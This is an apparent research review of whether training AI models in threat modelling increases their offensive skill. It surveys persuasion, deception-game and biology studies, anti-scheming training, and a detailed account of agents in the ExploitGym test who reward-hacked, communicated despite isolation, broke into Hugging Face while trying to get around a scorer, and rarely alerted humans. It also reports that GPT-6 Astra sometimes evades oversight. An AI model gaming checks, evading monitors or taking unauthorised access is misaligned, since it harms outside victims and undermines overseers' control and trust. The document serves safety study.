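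The team instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the same family as the one that never refused in CyberDualEval. Running it on the company's own computers also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company. Hugging Face did not name the commercial models, so outsiders cannot check how they would respond to the same log now. It advised other defenders to choose and vet a model of their own before they need one, and added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

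## Studies of manipulation, deception and biology

The refund agent in the earlier example has to recognise when a customer invents a complaint, and an email assistant has to recognise when a fraudster poses as the user's bank. Training a model to anticipate such manipulation might also make it better at manipulating people.

One reason to expect this comes from psychology. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites the argument that deception requires a theory of mind, an understanding of what other people believe, because a deceiver has to plan for the victim to believe something false. Anyone who wants to expose the lie has to work out the same plan, so in the simple model of overlap between attack and defence, this understanding belongs to the shared part, S. But a deceiver also needs skills outside S, such as inventing a story, keeping it consistent and wording it so that a particular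 person trusts it.

### Training models to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, in which the model argued for one side. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the researchers measured persuasion against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

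Researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. First, they fine-tuned two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which made no significant difference. Then they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the predictor chose one. Choosing replies this way made the Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which put it at least level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points.

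Prompting was about as effective as training. Models told to rely on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. In points, the prompt's average gain across all models was almost identical to the predictor's average gain on the Llama models, although the paper's abstract gives the largest gains as 51% from training and 27% from prompting. Someone using a commercial model would probably have gained more from the prompt.

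The predictor is the closest thing in this study to a model that anticipates manipulation. It wrote nothing to the participants itself, but it made other models more persuasive by choosing among their replies. A system that predicts which messages will sway people can therefore help a persuader as well as a defender. The predictor seems to have elicited an existing ability, because it did not change the models that wrote the replies.

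More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The predictor reduced the Llama models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive choices of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by 15.9 points. They estimated that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

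The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use invented information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Giving models information about the person they were talking to made them less than one point more persuasive. Threat modelling would teach a model about lies and individual weaknesses, so it is mildly reassuring that neither contributed much to political persuasion. Fraud is different because it depends on lying, as when a thief poses as a bank.

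### AI against expert persuaders

In June 2026, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere reported how AI models compared with skilled people at persuasion, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They gave six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructions but no training in persuasion. The people being persuaded did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The table shows how much further the AI moved opinions than each human group did, in points on a 100-point scale.

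| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm | 19 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

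The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. If volume explains most of the AI's lead, teaching a model more about human weaknesses might add little to this kind of persuasion.

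In a separate experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the exact multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers were also limited to text, whereas they usually work face to face.

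Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. This fading matters less for fraud, because the victim only needs to believe the story until the money has gone.

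People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener thought their partner had lied. People therefore need tools that can warn them, but the data used to build such tools can also help persuaders. The AI Security Institute does not allow the researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their effect on opinions could be used to train persuasion models. The predictor in the 2025 study learned from such data.

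### Games that score lying and lie detection separately

Some games measure how well a model resists and detects deception, which persuasion studies don't. In Among Us, a few players are secretly impostors who try to kill the others without getting caught. The other players, called crewmates, complete tasks, discuss their suspicions and vote to expel suspects.

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play 2,054 games of a text version of Among Us, each with two impostors and five crewmates. They used the Elo system from chess to rate each model separately as an impostor and as a crewmate. An impostor rated 200 points above the crewmates' average should win about 76% of the time. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better impostors than the other models, but smaller and older models did about as well as them in the crewmate role. Golechha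 and Garriga-Alonso concluded that progress was improving deception more than detection.

The scoring may exaggerate this difference. One crewmate among five has less influence on the result than one impostor among two, and crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks. Crewmate ratings would therefore be close together even if some models were much better at detecting impostors. The study also compared already trained models, so it can't establish whether training in one role improves performance in the other.

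Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters to play a game in which crewmates try to identify an impostor. The crewmates learned to listen by predicting, after each message, who the impostor was. They learned to speak through a reward equal to the change in the crewmates' combined confidence in the right answer. For example, if a message raises the probabilities that three crewmates give the real impostor from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the total rises from 0.9 to 1.6 and the speaker earns 0.7. When the researchers trained impostors, they used the same formula with the sign reversed.

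Crewmates trained in both listening and speaking won about twice as often as crewmates rewarded mainly for winning. Most of the improvement came from the listening training, and relatively little from the speaking reward. Sarkar and colleagues infer that better listening indirectly improved speaking, because crewmates without the speaking reward still shared useful suspicions. This is the nearest these game experiments come to showing that learning to detect deception also makes a model better at influencing others. The evidence is weak, though, because a crewmate who listens better also votes better, which would raise the win rate even if nobody spoke more persuasively.

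The trained crewmates, though on the defending side, also learned to make up evidence to get the right player expelled. Their reward depended on whether others reached the correct conclusion, with no penalty for lying. Sarkar and colleagues did not report how well these crewmates would have played as impostors, which would have tested the transfer more directly.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment that trained social reading (inferring hidden roles) and social influence (changing what other players do) separately. In the game Avalon, training in social reading raised one small model's accuracy at identifying players' teams from about 55% to 78%. To train social influence, five models played a werewolf's secret ally in another game and practised steering votes towards an innocent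 player. All five improved, with gains ranging from 2.1% to 28.7%.

Reading people and steering them can therefore both improve with practice, though reading improved more reliably. The experiments on separate skills tested each model only on the skill it had practised, so they do not show whether a model trained only to read people also became better at steering them. Zhang and colleagues could find out by testing their reading-trained models on the vote-steering task. Their paper is a preprint, and they describe one of its accuracy curves as a placeholder for an unfinished run.

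One of their results suggests that a model can get better at reading people without getting better at influencing them. In the game Avalon, the Assassin is on the evil side and can still win at the end by identifying Merlin, a good player. A model trained in this role won more often while saying less. It often gave short, agreeable answers and focused on the final guess. The example also shows that reading people can be used offensively, since the Assassin does it to choose a victim. A fraudster who can tell which customers are confused or lonely has a similar advantage.

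### Does learned deception work on new targets?

A model that learns to fool one opponent may fail against another. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), training raised the win rate of the hidden players, whom the majority side has to find, from 51.9% to 74.4% against Gemma-3-27B, but left it at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B. The majority side's gains did carry over to other opponents. Training beyond 180 steps raised the models' win rate in the games they practised from 81.1% to 85.6%, but lowered it in unfamiliar games from 54.4% to 44.7%.

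If this held outside games, it would help defenders, because it suggests that detection generalises better than deception. However, *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes deception as a "transferable meta-skill". In its simulated bidding contests, competing models drifted towards deceiving each other without being told to. The distinction between disposition and skill, which matters as much here as in cybersecurity, may reconcile the two findings, because a model could acquire a general inclination to deceive while its particular tricks worked only on familiar opponents.

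Models can also store what they learn about deception as ordinary text, which can be passed to another model without training. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), models wrote lessons for themselves after each game, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accumulated elaborate strategies for misleading other players. The researchers published the lessons for safety research, but warned that the same method could produce deceptive prompts for use outside the game.

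There are good reasons to doubt that deception skills learned in games would work on the public. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) examines an earlier deception system for hidden-role games and judges it almost useless in natural settings, because it depends on fixed roles, a short list of possible actions and opponents who update their beliefs predictably. Language models are less limited, since they deceive through ordinary conversation. But most of their opponents in these experiments were other models, which may be deceived by different lies than people are.

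### Training models to spot manipulation

Some recent projects build deception detectors directly. *AVCORP* (2026) provides training data that labels deceptive tactics and pairs them with reasoning about what the players believe about each other. This data is well suited to teaching a model to recognise lies, but it could also teach a model which tactic to choose, because explanations of how lies work also help in telling them.

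The risk depends partly on the type of detector. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) trains small classifiers to recognise replies in which an AI assistant exploits a customer's vulnerability. These classifiers only return a score, so they can't manipulate anyone by themselves. An attacker could still generate a dozen messages and send the one with the lowest score, much as Hackenburg's predictor selected persuasive replies. Keeping the scores private would make this harder.

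Another kind of detector examines the suspect model's internal activity instead of its words. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers on the activity of the model Phi-4 as it processed text in which an assistant pretended to be honest or dishonest. The classifiers distinguished deceptive from honest play in the game Among Us very accurately. This method doesn't require teaching any model how to deceive, but it works only for someone who can inspect the model's internals, so it can't help a customer who is called by a human fraudster.

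Defenders sometimes have to deceive as well. *Game of Phones* (2026) describes an AI system that takes over calls that a phone company or other service has flagged as scams. It poses as a victim and tries to waste as much of the scammer's time as possible. Like a scammer, it has to keep up a false identity and hold the other person's interest, so training for this job would probably transfer strongly to fraud. At the other extreme, the refund agent can check a complaint against delivery records without judging whether the customer sounds honest.

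The direct test would be to train one copy of a model to detect scams and another on harmless text, then compare how well each runs a scam. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) provides a suitable setting, in which eight existing models take turns as scammer and potential victim, and each faces all the others and a copy of itself. Adding the two trained copies would be straightforward. Without this comparison, the claim that detection training teaches manipulation rests mainly on the argument from theory of mind and on indirect evidence such as Hackenburg's predictor.

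### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the fear is that models will help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Written tests partly support this fear. The specially trained version of gpt-oss, for instance, beat the human expert baseline on questions about creating biological threats. But someone who knows the right answer may still ruin a sample by contaminating or mishandling it.

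*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and allowed only some of them to use language models. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or used short tasks. Hong's team registered its analysis plan before learning who was in which group, and independent assessors judged the results. Both steps make it hard for the researchers' expectations to influence the outcome.

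On the main outcome, 5.2% of the people with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five. The trial found no sign of a large benefit, but with so few successes, a trial of this size would probably miss even a doubling of the success rate.

A later analysis of the individual tasks estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a wide range of uncertainty. Individual tasks provide more data than the main outcome, because many people who fail overall still complete part of the work. A modest benefit on each task could also compound over a long procedure. Someone 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of five independent tasks would be about 5.4 times as likely to complete all five (1.4^5). This is only an illustration, since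 real tasks aren't independent, and the main result shows no such increase.

The trial measured how much models available in mid-2025 helped people, and more recent models may help novices more. It did not train any model in threat modelling or compare a trained model with an untrained one, so it does not estimate what such training would add. The trial does give a reason not to treat a model's score on written biology questions as a measure of what a beginner can do with its advice.

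### Why findings from cybersecurity may not carry over

These fields differ in how researchers recognise success and in what it requires besides the model's own skill.

| Field | How researchers score success | What else success depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | An automatic check for a crash, break-in or working patch | The target's software and defences |
| Persuasion | A change in stated opinions, or money given | The listener's attention, earlier views and trust |
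| Deception games | Wins, votes and correct guesses about roles | The other players, who are usually models |
| Laboratory biology | Assessors' judgement of physical results | Manual skill, equipment, materials and time |

How a skill is scored affects how easily developers can train a model in it. A program can check thousands of attempted exploits without human help, which suits reinforcement learning. Hackenburg's team needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid volunteers to learn what persuades people. Games cost less because models can play all the roles, but a model may then learn what fools other models rather than people. Feedback from laboratory experiments is slower still, and a failed experiment often doesn't reveal which step went wrong.

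General progress in AI also seems to affect hacking and persuasion differently. On the Firefox test, the rate of full exploits by Anthropic's Opus models rose from under 1% to over 50% within months, without deliberate training in hacking. In the 2025 persuasion study, models built with ten times the computing power were only 1.6 points more persuasive, and among the commercial models, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, so ordinary training choices can change persuasiveness unintentionally.

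Hackers, fraudsters and laboratory novices also differ in how easily they can try again. A hacker can often retry on a private copy of the same program. A fraudster who has aroused someone's suspicion may not get another chance with that person, but he can approach thousands of others and needs only a few to believe him. A small improvement in persuasion could therefore earn him a lot of money, even though it would look unimpressive in an experiment that measures the average effect on each listener. A novice in a laboratory has neither advantage, because each attempt uses up time and materials.

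Defence may also gain less from training outside cybersecurity. Developers can often fix a software flaw for everyone who installs a patch, but there is no equivalent fix for people's tendency to believe a confident stranger. A model that finds a new kind of scam can help a bank change its procedures, but many victims will still have to recognise the lie themselves or rely on a tool that warns them in time. The same rise in offensive skill could therefore do more harm in fraud than in software.

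Manipulation has no clear equivalent of the step from a crash to a working exploit. CyberDualEval's experts could place a proof of concept on a scale by asking how much work an attacker would still have to do. A persuasive message is already complete, and the same words can be honest advice from one sender and part of a fraud from another. A developer who wanted to teach only the defensive part would have to restrict the form of the training, for example by training a model to label messages but never to write them. Biology has a firmer boundary in one respect, because someone with a written answer must still do the laboratory work. Hong's trial suggests that this work was a serious obstacle for novices in 2025.

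## Tests and incidents in which models reasoned about their own oversight

A model that can find weak points in a program or in a person's judgement might also find them in its own oversight. Threat modelling involves asking who could catch an attack, and how. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks the refund agent how a dishonest employee could approve false refunds unnoticed. A good answer would mention the log, the daily limit and the manager who reviews large claims. All three also constrain the agent, so in answering, the agent works out how the shop oversees it.

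### From the skill to the harm

Working this out does no harm by itself. To cause harm, the agent would also need a motive for avoiding the checks, accurate knowledge of them, and an opportunity to act. Training in threat modelling would probably affect each of these requirements very differently.

| What the harm requires | Likely effect of training in threat modelling |
|---|---|
| Skill at finding weak points in oversight | Increases it, because the model asks the same questions of a different system |
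| A motive for avoiding oversight | Little, unless the training rewards the model for getting around rules |
| Knowledge of the checks in place | Some, because the model learns how monitoring usually works but not what one developer has installed |
| An opportunity | None directly, because the developer decides what the model can reach, though a skilled hacker may create its own opening |

An agent whose only goal is to pass a test has a reason to deceive whatever marks the test, even if it is not hostile towards the people in charge. That includes automatic marking, which is also part of oversight.

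### Teaching models rules against covert action

The nearest thing to a controlled experiment on this subject is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The researchers measured a broader class of behaviour they called covert action, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to a task.

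"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" (2025) describes how researchers wrote a short set of rules against covert action and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about the rules before acting. In 26 tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

After the training, however, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Further experiments indicated that this evaluation awareness itself made covert action less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models that recognised a test and behaved well for that reason, but the study could not determine how much.

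The result is still mildly encouraging for teaching models about misconduct, because reasoning about deception did not make these models more deceptive in the tests. But the rules concerned what the model itself should not do. Teaching threat modelling would also cover how people detect misconduct and where detection fails, which the experiment did not test.

The study also followed a separate reinforcement learning run meant to improve a model's capabilities rather than reduce covert action. Evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during this run. The rules can't have caused that rise, so a model can become much better at noticing tests without being taught about covert action. The figures depend on what the model wrote down, so part of the increase could come from it writing down thoughts it had previously left out.

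Test results are harder to interpret when a model recognises the test, because they show only how it behaves when it expects to be observed. Recognising a test is not misconduct, and many test scenarios are obviously artificial.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is evidence from outside an artificial scenario. It began with ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent has to turn a particular software flaw into a working exploit. OpenAI's August report attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and the rest to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters to measure what the models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

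Three investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

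The agents mostly discussed tasks that may have had no solution. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

OpenAI had told the agents to use only the specified flaw and had said that any other approach would fail. The agents soon found a shortcut to the correct answers. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine their records and reject answers they had not earned. They then spent days looking for ways around this check, and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn more about the check.

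In fact OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Like a threat modeller, they had asked who could catch them and how, but they got the answer wrong. Accurate knowledge of oversight would help a model evade it, but here a mistaken belief was enough to cause real damage. Leaving texts about oversight out of the agents' training would not have been enough to prevent the mistake, because they could read about the test while they worked.

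Accounts of the agents' motives differ somewhat. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August report also describes a search for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for roughly 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%.

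An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully. The distinction is also fairly fine, since an agent could want either kind of information to get a passing score on a task it could not do.

Both investigations found many attempts to mislead automatic checks but little sign that the agents were trying to mislead human reviewers. The second finding is somewhat reassuring, but the METR and Redwood team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

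Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but these concerns rarely stopped them. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI could also have removed the agents' opportunity to get out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. Agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The agents' skill also mattered, because they got out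 by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

### Threat modelling or reward for scores?

OpenAI attributes the incident to impossible tasks, persistence, messages from other agents and, above all, reward hacking. Its explanation does not mention training in threat modelling. When the company reviewed the research model's training, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for cheating. One agent was supposed to recreate software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

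OpenAI also found that, during one of the training runs behind the research model, agents increasingly explored off-limits parts of their environment, most often when the tools they needed were missing or broken. During the ExploitGym tests, agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the unauthorised discussions. These findings suggest that the model had learned to keep going until it got a score, by any available means. A model that Anthropic deliberately trained to seek reward attacked outside systems in simulations after earning rewards for cheating, which shows that such training can produce this kind of behaviour.

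The explanation is persuasive but incomplete. OpenAI reviewed the training afterwards but did not retrain the model without the faulty rewards to see whether the behaviour disappeared. OpenAI was also reporting on an incident it was responsible for, and it had details of the research model's training removed from the independent report. Outsiders therefore don't know how much practice in hacking the model had. If it had a lot, it learned to look for weaknesses and to chase rewards at the same time, and the two are hard to separate.

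The METR and Redwood investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that, shortly before the investigation began, METR had proposed that inquiries into such incidents should also try to trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs.

None of these sources isolates the effect of teaching a model threat modelling. The anti-scheming study taught models something else, and the models in the reports on Hugging Face differed from other models in many aspects of their training. Neither the study nor the reports compared a model taught threat modelling with an otherwise identical model that wasn't.

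The rival explanations may also apply to different parts of the chain of events. Reward for scores is the best available explanation of why the agents tried to get around the scorer, but it does not explain how they gained the considerable hacking skill needed to break into a company's servers. That skill could have come from general progress, from practice in security, or from both. On this reading, teaching threat modelling would be most dangerous in a model that has already learned to prioritise its score over its instructions.

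After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the software and standing instructions used in OpenAI's coding product could reduce the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. These presumably did little to reduce the models' underlying ability, so a developer may be able to prevent much of this behaviour without making a model worse at security. However, the result comes from OpenAI's own test, and a model might recognise that test too.

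### Better conduct and greater risk

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both described models that behaved better than their predecessors in tests but were in some ways harder to oversee. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers how Claude Mythos Preview might misuse its access inside an organisation, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic estimates separately the chance that the model would attempt something harmful and the chance that the attempt would succeed.

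Some invented figures show why this separation matters. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000, and 1% of the attempts succeed, giving one success per million tasks. A successor that makes half as many attempts but succeeds in 10% of them would be five times as dangerous, with five successes per million tasks, even though it behaves better.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview. It called the model its best-aligned so far, but said the model's skill in programming and cybersecurity made it better able to work around restrictions. The company judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic was mainly concerned about what the model might do to finish a difficult task, and did not think the model had dangerous long-term goals.

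If the model's hacking skill was a by-product of general progress, as Anthropic says, leaving out lessons in threat modelling would not have prevented this risk. The risk report also partly supports the explanation based on rewards. Anthropic had checked its training environments for rewards that encouraged cheating and fixed many, but it missed some. During training, the model sometimes tried to gain more access when something blocked its work, and Anthropic saw related behaviour when people used the model.

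Two of Anthropic's other remarks weaken its reassurance. Its earlier models had shown no sign of pursuing hidden goals in wide use. This is some evidence about their successors, but Anthropic gave it less weight because Mythos Preview was such a large advance. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring and security processes. It considered these errors acceptable for Mythos Preview but not for more capable models. Before letting employees use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems. It had never run such a check before.

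OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability and that OpenAI strengthened its protections as a result. At this level, a model with suitable tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an account of the model's system card by the consultancy Futurum Group, reports that OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings of misconduct as Sol. It never tried to get around the separate model that reviews risky actions, whereas Sol did so in 5% of cases. A model can therefore become much better at hacking while its measured conduct improves, which counts against the idea that hacking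 skill itself corrupts a model's disposition.

However, Astra also writes shorter, more compressed reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that people and programs are substantially less able to monitor the model through its reasoning. Warnings based on this reasoning could become rarer even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. The absence of attempts to get around the reviewing model is stronger evidence, because an attempt is an action and would normally leave a trace whatever the model wrote. Even so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, OpenAI concedes in its launch material that Astra still sometimes tries to evade human oversight.

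OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on what it calls verbalised metagaming, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or rewarded. The agents in the ExploitGym tests did something similar. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

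### Models that report what they foresee

The best argument for teaching threat modelling, despite the risk to oversight, is that a model that can foresee failures can also warn people about them. The shop's refund agent might notice that nobody checks the daily total and tell the owner. An agent that never thought about such gaps could neither exploit this one deliberately nor report it, and a fraudster might find it first.

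The Hugging Face incident is discouraging about whether agents will report each other to humans. Wijk and colleagues searched all the records for agents that considered alerting a human to what other agents were doing. They found between three and six, none of which did so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One noted that there was no user to notify.

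A few agents acted on their concerns in other ways. One refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. Another asked the group for permission to email a researcher for access to private data, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person). One agent found a private key in a log and called for urgent containment, but it sent the warning to the other agents.

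These agents could recognise a problem but lacked both the habit of telling a person and an obvious way to do so. Developers could give every agent a simple way to contact a human, and reward it during training for reporting that a task is impossible. OpenAI similarly plans to train its models to be more honest about their actions and failures. It also plans to include more material early in training on the dangers of unauthorised access and destructive actions, which is close to teaching defensive threat modelling. It has not yet published results for either measure.

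A model can also report on other models. OpenAI ran its reviewing model on the actions of some of the agents involved in the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. A reviewer needs some adversarial reasoning to do this well. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading for the METR and Redwood team, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Better training in threat modelling might have helped it notice this, if the problem was a lack of skill rather than too much sympathy with the agent.

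OpenAI also intends to have its own models search its research systems continuously for flaws. Yudkowsky warned against roughly this kind of search, one that hurts an AI's makers if it finds something. The plan is clearly useful because an escaping agent would otherwise be the first to find the flaws. But the models will sometimes find a flaw before any person does, so OpenAI will need a way to check that they report everything they find, perhaps by planting flaws and counting how many the models report.

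## What a controlled measurement of uplift requires

To measure what threat-modelling training adds, researchers need copies of one model that differ only in whether their training covered threat modelling. Comparing a trained copy with an untrained one is not enough, because practice on any hard problems can teach a model to plan, use its tools and recover from mistakes, all of which help an attacker. For example, most of gpt-oss's failures on hacking challenges had little to do with security, and training on almost any long, difficult task might have fixed some of them.

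### Three copies of one model

The experiment therefore needs a third copy, the control, which gets the same amount of training in hard reasoning unrelated to security, such as maths or scheduling puzzles. The uplift from threat modelling is the difference in performance between the copy trained in it and the control. The difference between the control and the untrained copy shows how much any demanding training would have helped.

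The threat-modelling course and the control course should match in number of examples, computing power, task length and training method. If an automatic checker rewards the model in one course, one should do so in the other. A control course in debugging would teach part of the skill that attackers and defenders share, so the measured uplift would probably be smaller than with a control course in maths. A sensible subject for the control is whatever the developer would teach instead of threat modelling.

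All three copies then take the same tests of defence and offence in several fields, such as software flaws, prompt injection, fraud and gaps in the monitoring of an AI agent. CyberDualEval used similar logic when it compared exploits with and without a proof of concept, but it varied the information given to the model rather than the model's training.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, the untrained copy succeeds at 30% of the offensive tasks, the control copy at 36% and the threat-modelling copy at 44%. The uplift from threat modelling is 44 − 36 = 8 percentage points. A developer without a control copy would report 14 points, but 6 of those come from extra training of any kind.

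The control copy succeeds on 44% of the defensive tasks and the threat-modelling copy on 60%, a gain of 16 percentage points. The transfer ratio is 8/16 = 0.5, so the course raised the success rate on offensive tasks by half a point for each point it added on defensive tasks.

### How many tasks the experiment needs

A different set of tasks would have given slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and gives formulas for the resulting uncertainty. If each copy attempts its own 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the 8-point gap is:

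√(0.36 × 0.64 / 100 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 100) ≈ 0.069, or about 7 points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −5.5 to 21.5 points. A test this small could not distinguish a useless course from one that greatly improved the model's ability to attack.

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For a true gap of 8 points, the number of tasks per copy is:

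(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 0.08² ≈ 580

Giving both copies the same tasks reduces this number, because neither copy can then get an easier set by luck. Suppose both copies solve 28 of 100 shared tasks, neither solves 48, only the threat-modelling copy solves 16, and only the control copy solves 8. The scores are still 44% and 36%, but the standard error falls to 4.8 points, and about 290 shared tasks would give 80% power. The size of the reduction depends on how far the same tasks are hard for both copies. In this example, 100 tasks are still too few, since a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would happen 15% of the time by chance.

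Averaging several attempts at each task also helps, because it reduces the noise from randomness in a model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this randomness usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. If it caused three-quarters of the remaining noise in the example, five attempts per task would cut the number of tasks needed from about 290 to about 120. Each copy would make about twice as many attempts in total, but good security tasks are often scarcer than computing time.

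These numbers apply only if the tasks are independent. Ten tasks that depend on the same flaw provide much less information than ten unrelated ones. Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits, for example, mostly used the same two flaws. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Offsetting an increase that large takes nine times as many tasks.

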